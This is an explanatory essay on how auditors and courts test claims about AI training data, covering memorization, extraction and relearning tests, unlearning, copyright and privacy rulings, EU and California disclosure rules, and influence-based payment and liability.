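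The auditor starts with extraction. Before unlearning, the model had a 20 percent chance of continuing a typical passage word for word. Now it is no more likely to do this for any passage than for passages from a newer guide by the same writers, which it never saw. On multiple-choice questions about the altitudes, the model scores 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. So far, the results support the developer's claim.

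After the unlearned model passes the extraction test, the auditor gives it a relearning test by fine-tuning it on the altitudes of 160 springs and asking about the other 40. The model gets 30 right. An older model, which finished training before the guide came out, gets 11 right after the same fine-tuning. Learning the 160 altitudes therefore doesn't explain the unlearned model's score. It must have kept many of the other 40 in its weights, so it fails the relearning test.

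Neither result shows whether the guide still affects what the model tells hikers. The model recommends boiling water for five minutes in 30 percent of its answers, the same as before unlearning. The advice might come from the guide or from hundreds of other pages. To find out, the developer would have to train several models without the guide. If they also recommended five minutes in about 30 percent of answers, the guide had made no noticeable difference to the advice. If they averaged 12 percent, the unlearned model would still show the guide's influence. The hidden altitudes can't settle this, because a model can remember how high a spring is even if that doesn't affect its advice on boiling water.

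### Which test fits which demand

A privacy deletion request is mainly about the first promise. The best evidence is a search for every copy of the person's data, followed by a verified record of retraining without it. Finding the copies is difficult. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures should include family photos, or photos in which the person is only in the background. If the developer uses an approximate method instead, the auditor should run a membership test for each item against models retrained without it, since an average can hide a failure on a single record. If the person also worries about what the model might reveal, the auditor should run extraction tests and ask the model about private facts, because it may be able to infer them even after the data is deleted.

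The extraction test best fits a copyright order to stop reproducing a work. It should count near-verbatim copies, allow many attempts and include a matched comparison. If the developer relies on an output filter, the auditor should test the complete service. If the weights are public, the auditor should test the model alone, because users can remove the filter. Even a thorough extraction test covers only part of copyright, which can also protect against similar works that don't share exact wording. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures that could still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were people's own photographs of the character. An order to delete the training copies would require the same evidence as a privacy request.

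For hazardous knowledge, the relearning test is the most informative of these if the auditor uses independent facts and runs the same procedure on a model that never had the knowledge. Low WMDP scores are not enough, as the five-example recovery showed. Proof that the developer deleted certain papers is not enough either, since a model can work out hazardous knowledge from harmless text or read it in the prompt. Relearning tests cover facts but not skills, so the auditor should also test the capability directly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

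## Training data claims in law and regulation

A court can order a developer to delete a work or stop reproducing it only after someone has shown that the developer broke the law. The accusation determines which claim about training data the accuser has to prove. Copying an article into a training set may infringe copyright even if the model retains nothing of it, so the accuser has to prove presence. Someone who argues that the model itself is an illegal copy has to prove memorization. An author who wants royalties in proportion to a book's contribution, or an injured user who blames a particular set of data, has to prove influence.

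Courts have ruled mainly on presence and memorization, and several of the most important rulings are provisional or under appeal.

### Public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Under a template the European Commission issued in July 2025, companies report the amount of data in very broad ranges, name large public datasets, and list the websites that supplied the most scraped content. Most companies have to list the top 10 percent of domains by volume, but small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

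California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires less detail about sources and does not require a list of websites. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including who supplied them, roughly how many items they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material.

Neither law requires a developer to say whether it used a particular article. The hiking magazine might find its domain in an EU summary, which would show that the developer scraped the site but not which pages it kept. If the article reached the model through reprints on small websites, the summary might not list those domains.

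### A case without evidence of presence

Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, sued Google in Hungary, claiming that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and had reproduced those articles in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the EU, two of them about training.

On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the EU, recommended that it decline to answer the training questions. He considered them hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained the models on Like Company's articles (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, Court of Justice of the EU, 2026). He also considered that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is the kind of use the publishers' right covers.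 An earlier commentary on the case, Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, had called the connection between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best".

Gemini can look up web pages while it answers, so an answer that repeats a news article may come from a page it has just retrieved. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, accepts that the chatbot had presumably used the company's articles to answer questions, but finds nothing to support the assumption that they were in the training data. This is the right inference, because when a chatbot can search the web, its answers are weak evidence of what it trained on unless the tester has turned search off.

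Szpunar thinks answers based on retrieved articles can infringe a publisher's rights. It matters whether the chatbot bypassed a barrier such as a paywall, and whether the answer reuses so much of the article's expression that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may repeat the facts in an article.

Szpunar also addressed the training questions in case the court decides to answer them. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, and Szpunar thinks it generally allows developers to train on protected works. The opinion does not bind the court, whose judges were starting their deliberations when it was published.

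### How the developer obtained the copies

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, proving data presence did not require testing the model. Three authors sued Anthropic in California for copying their books, and the company defended the copying as fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed uses. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning print books Anthropic had bought were both fair use. He did not accept that defense for the pirated books the company had downloaded and kept in a permanent library.

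In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The judge had found that it stored more than seven million pirated copies (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). To qualify for the settlement, a book had to be in one of the pirate libraries that Anthropic downloaded and meet conditions such as copyright registration. The copyright owner did not have to show that Anthropic had trained a model on the book.

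The case therefore depended on whether the copies were purchased or pirated, which none of the tests in the earlier sections can determine. A purchased copy and a pirated copy of a novel can contain exactly the same words, and training on either would then produce the same model. The evidence has to come from download records, receipts and internal messages.

### Song lyrics from ChatGPT

In the clearest ruling on memorization, the Munich Regional Court found in November 2025 that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs both in its models and in ChatGPT's answers. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with simple prompts, such as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos", and received exact or slightly altered versions.

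Comparing the song lyrics with ChatGPT's answers was enough to convince the Munich Regional Court that the model had memorized the lyrics, even though the court did not know exactly what OpenAI had trained on (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and does not always give the same answer. The judges replied that a model can contain a work even if the work is stored only as probabilities. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, they also thought the songs were too long and complex for the resemblance to be a coincidence.

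The court inferred memorization from the outputs without a matched comparison. For a long lyric, this inference seems safe, because a model is very unlikely to guess several verses of an unfamiliar song. A short, repetitive chorus would be weaker evidence. GEMA could have strengthened its case by also asking the models for lyrics to songs released after their training ended. The outputs could not show which website the lyrics came from, but GEMA didn't need to know that, because it represents the songwriters, not a website.

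The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, pay damages, and disclose how extensively it had used them and the revenue it had earned from them. Each violation could lead to a fine of up to €250,000. The court also held that the text and data mining exception covers assembling a training set but not the training that follows, which conflicts with Szpunar's later opinion. OpenAI has appealed.

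On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favor against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. As *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports, Suno denied directly copying the six songs in the case but admitted using at least one of them, "Forever Young", while developing its system. The court barred Suno from reproducing certain works or training on them without permission. This ruling was also not final when announced.

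### News articles published after training

The Indian news agency ANI also sued OpenAI over both training and outputs, but its evidence was much weaker. On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court refused a temporary injunction. OpenAI had admitted temporarily storing ANI's works during training, according to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, so presence was not in dispute. Justice Amit Bansal held that this storage was probably lawful under an exception for private or personal use, including research.

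The court found that the ChatGPT answers ANI had submitted were not substantially similar to its articles and did not establish that the model had memorized them, according to exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI*. The articles ANI relied on were also newer than the models' training data, according to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*.

A matched comparison would use articles published after training as controls. Even a word-for-word copy of one would have shown only that ChatGPT had obtained the article some other way, such as through a web search. ANI needed to test older articles with search turned off.

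These findings are provisional and the lawsuit continues. ANI has appealed, and the court formally notified OpenAI of the appeal on September 15 (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*). ANI argues that Indian law allows only "fair dealing" for listed purposes, not the broader American "fair use" (Business Standard, 2026, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*).

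### Images in Stable Diffusion

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. UK copyright law covers copying done in the UK, so knowing that a work was in the training data was not enough.

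Getty still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy", which would make it unlawful to import into the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025. In a passage of the judgment quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025), she wrote that the final weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". She considered it irrelevant that Stability had copied the images to train the model.

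The English and Munich rulings take different views of what weights contain, and The Decoder describes them as directly contradictory, but the claimants had also argued different things. GEMA showed that a model could reproduce particular lyrics. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing a copy, so it used evidence about the training process to support a claim about the model. The English ruling therefore gives little guidance on a model that demonstrably reproduces a photograph.

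The judgment also confuses influence with memorization. To explain why the weights do not store images, it says that a single training image has "only a limited impact" on them. That is probably true of most images, but it does not rule out memorization of a particular one. A small change to the weights can be enough to store a text or picture, especially if the training data contains many copies of it.

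Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

### How easily a text has to come out

No US court has decided whether a model can contain a copy of a memorized work. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that courts will find that a model contains a copy only if the work is easy to extract. Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper is the computer scientist whose work on matched comparisons appears in earlier sections.

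The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" in a form permanent or stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it. A file on a hard drive qualifies, although it contains only ones and zeros. It is less clear whether a work is fixed in a model that reproduces it only on some attempts.

Lemley and Cooper think the first *Harry Potter* book is probably fixed in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model a short passage from the opening, and it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Their procedure involves no randomness, so it gives the same result every time. They compare the model to a program that stores instructions for producing the book.

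They got a different result with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model named some of the novel's characters but did not reproduce the text, even after thousands of attempts. They conclude that the model contains no copy of the book in any meaningful legal sense, as far as current methods can show.

Whether a model contains a work is harder to decide when a user can extract the work only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a model produces an infringing passage once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 outputs were not stored in the model beforehand, so Lemley and Cooper doubt that a court would say the infringing passage was. They point out that Microsoft Word can also produce any novel, but nobody thinks it contains them all. They compare the model to a set of ingredients rather than a finished dish.

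This comparison understates the difference between the memorized passage and the rest. The memorized passage might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each alternative has one in 100 million. Word does not make one novel more likely than another. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge this and accept that the model has memorized the passage in the technical sense, but argue that the law will require more than memorization.

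An auditor applying their test would therefore need to measure extraction as well as memorization. The two can differ greatly, as they did for *The Da Vinci Code*. "Straightforward" also has no fixed meaning, so a model could begin to count as a copy because someone invented a better search method, even though its weights had not changed.

Other scholars use different standards for deciding whether a model contains a copy. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), by Cooper and James Grimmelmann, proposes that the probability of producing a near-exact copy must be high enough to rule out coincidence, which is close to what a matched comparison tests. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, argues that reconstructing training data does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy, because the result depends too much on the prompt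 and on prior knowledge. Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt affects whether memorized text becomes visible, not whether the model stored it. Their reply is convincing when the extraction method has controls that rule out the prompt as the source of the text, but some published methods lack them.

If a court finds that a model contains a copy of a copyrighted work, the developer may be liable even if no user ever sees the text, and everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy. The court could also order the model destroyed. The developer could still argue that the copy is fair use, or that it is too trivial to count because safeguards keep users from reaching it. Lemley and Cooper themselves call the likely result unsatisfying as policy, partly because it would expose developers of open-weight models to more damages than companies that keep their weights private.

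Lemley discloses that he represented the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. The disclosure matters because a rule that excludes weakly memorized works would help AI companies. But the same rule would make Llama 3.1 70B a copy of *Harry Potter*, which would be against Meta's interests.

### Personal data in a model

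In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If it is, EU privacy law does not apply to the model itself. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that language models store no personal data. The Board disagreed and said that regulators must examine each model separately.

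Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if two probabilities are both insignificant: that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A model that outputs a person's phone number once in 1,000 attempts could easily fail this test, although a novel with the same probability might not count as a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test. A model would probably pass the opinion's test if a text containing personal data took 10²¹ attempts to extract.

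The Board also suggests that regulators look at how well a model resists several attacks, including membership inference. That makes sense for privacy, because a record's presence in the training data can itself reveal something sensitive. If a model was trained only on the records of patients at a cancer clinic, showing that someone's record was in the data also shows that they were a patient there.

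Regulators can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, or order it to erase the data or the whole model. A developer that offers unlearning instead would face the problems described in the previous section.

### Paying creators by influence

Some researchers want to pay creators according to how much their work contributed to a model. Wang, Deng and colleagues proposed one method in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024). It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. If v(S) is the value of a model trained on the data of a group of owners S, then owner i receives

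φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of owners and the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. In words, the owners join one at a time, and each receives the value that their data adds, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose the hiking magazine and a mountaineering club both license their guides to a developer. A model trained on either guide alone would earn $10,000, and a model trained on both would earn $12,000. Whoever joins first adds $10,000 and whoever joins second adds $2,000, so each receives the average of the two, $6,000. If the developer instead paid each owner only the revenue it would lose without that owner's guide, each would receive $2,000 and the remaining $8,000 would go to neither owner.

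The main difficulty is that an exact calculation for 20 owners requires evaluating 2²⁰ models, or more than a million. Sampling some of the possible orders of owners or using influence estimates would reduce the computation, but influence estimates often disagree with the results of retraining.

Near-duplicates are a problem here too. If the magazine's article and the club's article are interchangeable, each owner receives half the money. If the magazine registers its twelve reprints as separate works, it receives twelve thirteenths. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as the same item.

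Individual payments might also be too small to be worth calculating. Lemley and Cooper cite the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, who argues that individual licenses are impractical because the value each book adds to a model is small and uncertain. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the Delhi High Court similarly thought that requiring licenses from many sources would make developing language models unviable. An Indian government working paper had proposed a compulsory license instead, with royalties based on the developer's revenue, so that no one would need to measure each work's influence.

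Private contracts may adopt influence measurements before courts do, because the parties to a contract can agree to accept an imperfect measurement that a defendant in court could challenge. In September 2025 the Swedish music rights society STIM launched a license for AI music that requires the use of attribution software to trace generated songs to the works that influenced them.

### Blaming data for a harm

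Most people who sue over a harmful answer only need to show that the answer caused the harm. But if they blame the developer's choice of data, they also have to prove that the data influenced the answer. Suppose a hiker falls ill after a chatbot recommends drinking untreated stream water, and argues that the developer was negligent to train on a forum full of such advice. The hiker has to show that the model would probably have answered differently if it hadn't been trained on the forum.

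Let p₁ be the share of answers that give the dangerous advice when the training data includes the forum, and p₀ the share when it does not. If the forum never prevents the bad advice, the probability that it was responsible for a given bad answer is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If the forum raises the share from 10 to 15 percent, this probability is one third. The hiker would lose under the usual civil standard, which requires a claim to be more likely true than not, even though the forum clearly made the model worse. For the hiker to win, the forum would have to more than double the share. US courts have used the same reasoning in lawsuits over toxic substances, where a plaintiff can show that a chemical raises the risk of a disease but not that it caused the plaintiff's own illness.

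Estimating p₀ requires models trained without the forum, which the hiker cannot produce and the developer has little reason to provide. Influence scores would be less expensive, but no court or regulator appears to have accepted them as evidence of training data's effect on a model. US federal courts consider whether an expert's method has a known error rate and whether other specialists accept it. Both would be hard to show for influence scores, because their accuracy varies so much with the model and how they are calculated.

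Meta offered a different kind of influence evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another lawsuit by authors. It argued that a single book changed its model's benchmark scores by less than 0.06 percent, which was no different from noise. Even if that is correct, the authors' books could still have been valuable to Meta as a group. The court ruled for Meta in June 2025, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

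Regulators can base a penalty on the presence of data in training, without determining how much it influenced the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos, regardless of how much the photos had improved the models.

### Who has to prove what

In a copyright case, the owner normally has to prove that the defendant copied the work. For training data this is a heavy burden, because the developer has the evidence. Courts have nevertheless rarely had to decide a dispute about presence on technical grounds:

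| Case | What the court had to go on |
|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Anthropic accepted that it had copied the books and argued fair use |
| *ANI v OpenAI* | OpenAI admitted storing ANI's works during training |
| *GEMA v Suno* | Suno admitted using at least one of the songs |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | ChatGPT's answers, from which the court inferred memorization |
| *Like Company v Google* | No evidence of training on the articles, according to the Advocate General |

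None of these outcomes depended on membership inference. A publisher with only a membership test would have to defend the test's false positive rate. The January 2026 study by Ertan and colleagues suggests that a developer could also make the test less reliable by rewriting its training data.

Court-ordered disclosure can remove the need for such a test. US courts allow both sides to demand evidence before trial. In the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched the training data on computers that OpenAI provided. Finding an article this way proves presence directly, and the same access could supply unused documents for a matched comparison. The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. Unlike extraction experiments, these can show how often ordinary users receive copied text.

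Disclosure is less helpful for settling claims about influence, because a reliable answer would still require retraining. A court could order the developer to train smaller models with and without the disputed data. The parties would then argue about whether the results apply to the full-sized model.

In many other countries, courts order less disclosure before trial. GEMA had to win its case in Munich before the court ordered OpenAI to disclose how it had used the lyrics. A publisher whose articles a model has not memorized may therefore need evidence that they were in the training data before it can see the records that would prove it.

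Some existing and proposed rules put the burden of proof on the developer. Under EU privacy law, a company that claims its model is anonymous has to document why. If a regulator cannot confirm the claim from that documentation, it can conclude that the company has failed to meet its obligations. Under a copyright bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025, a court would presume that an AI company had used a work if some indication made this plausible, and the company would have to prove otherwise.

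Such a presumption would help a publisher in Like Company's position, but a chatbot's answers should count as an indication of training only if the chatbot could not have looked up the article. Otherwise, a company could be presumed to have trained on an article that its chatbot had found on the web. Even with the presumption, GEMA would have needed the lyrics that ChatGPT produced, because proof that OpenAI had trained on the songs would not have shown that its models contained them.
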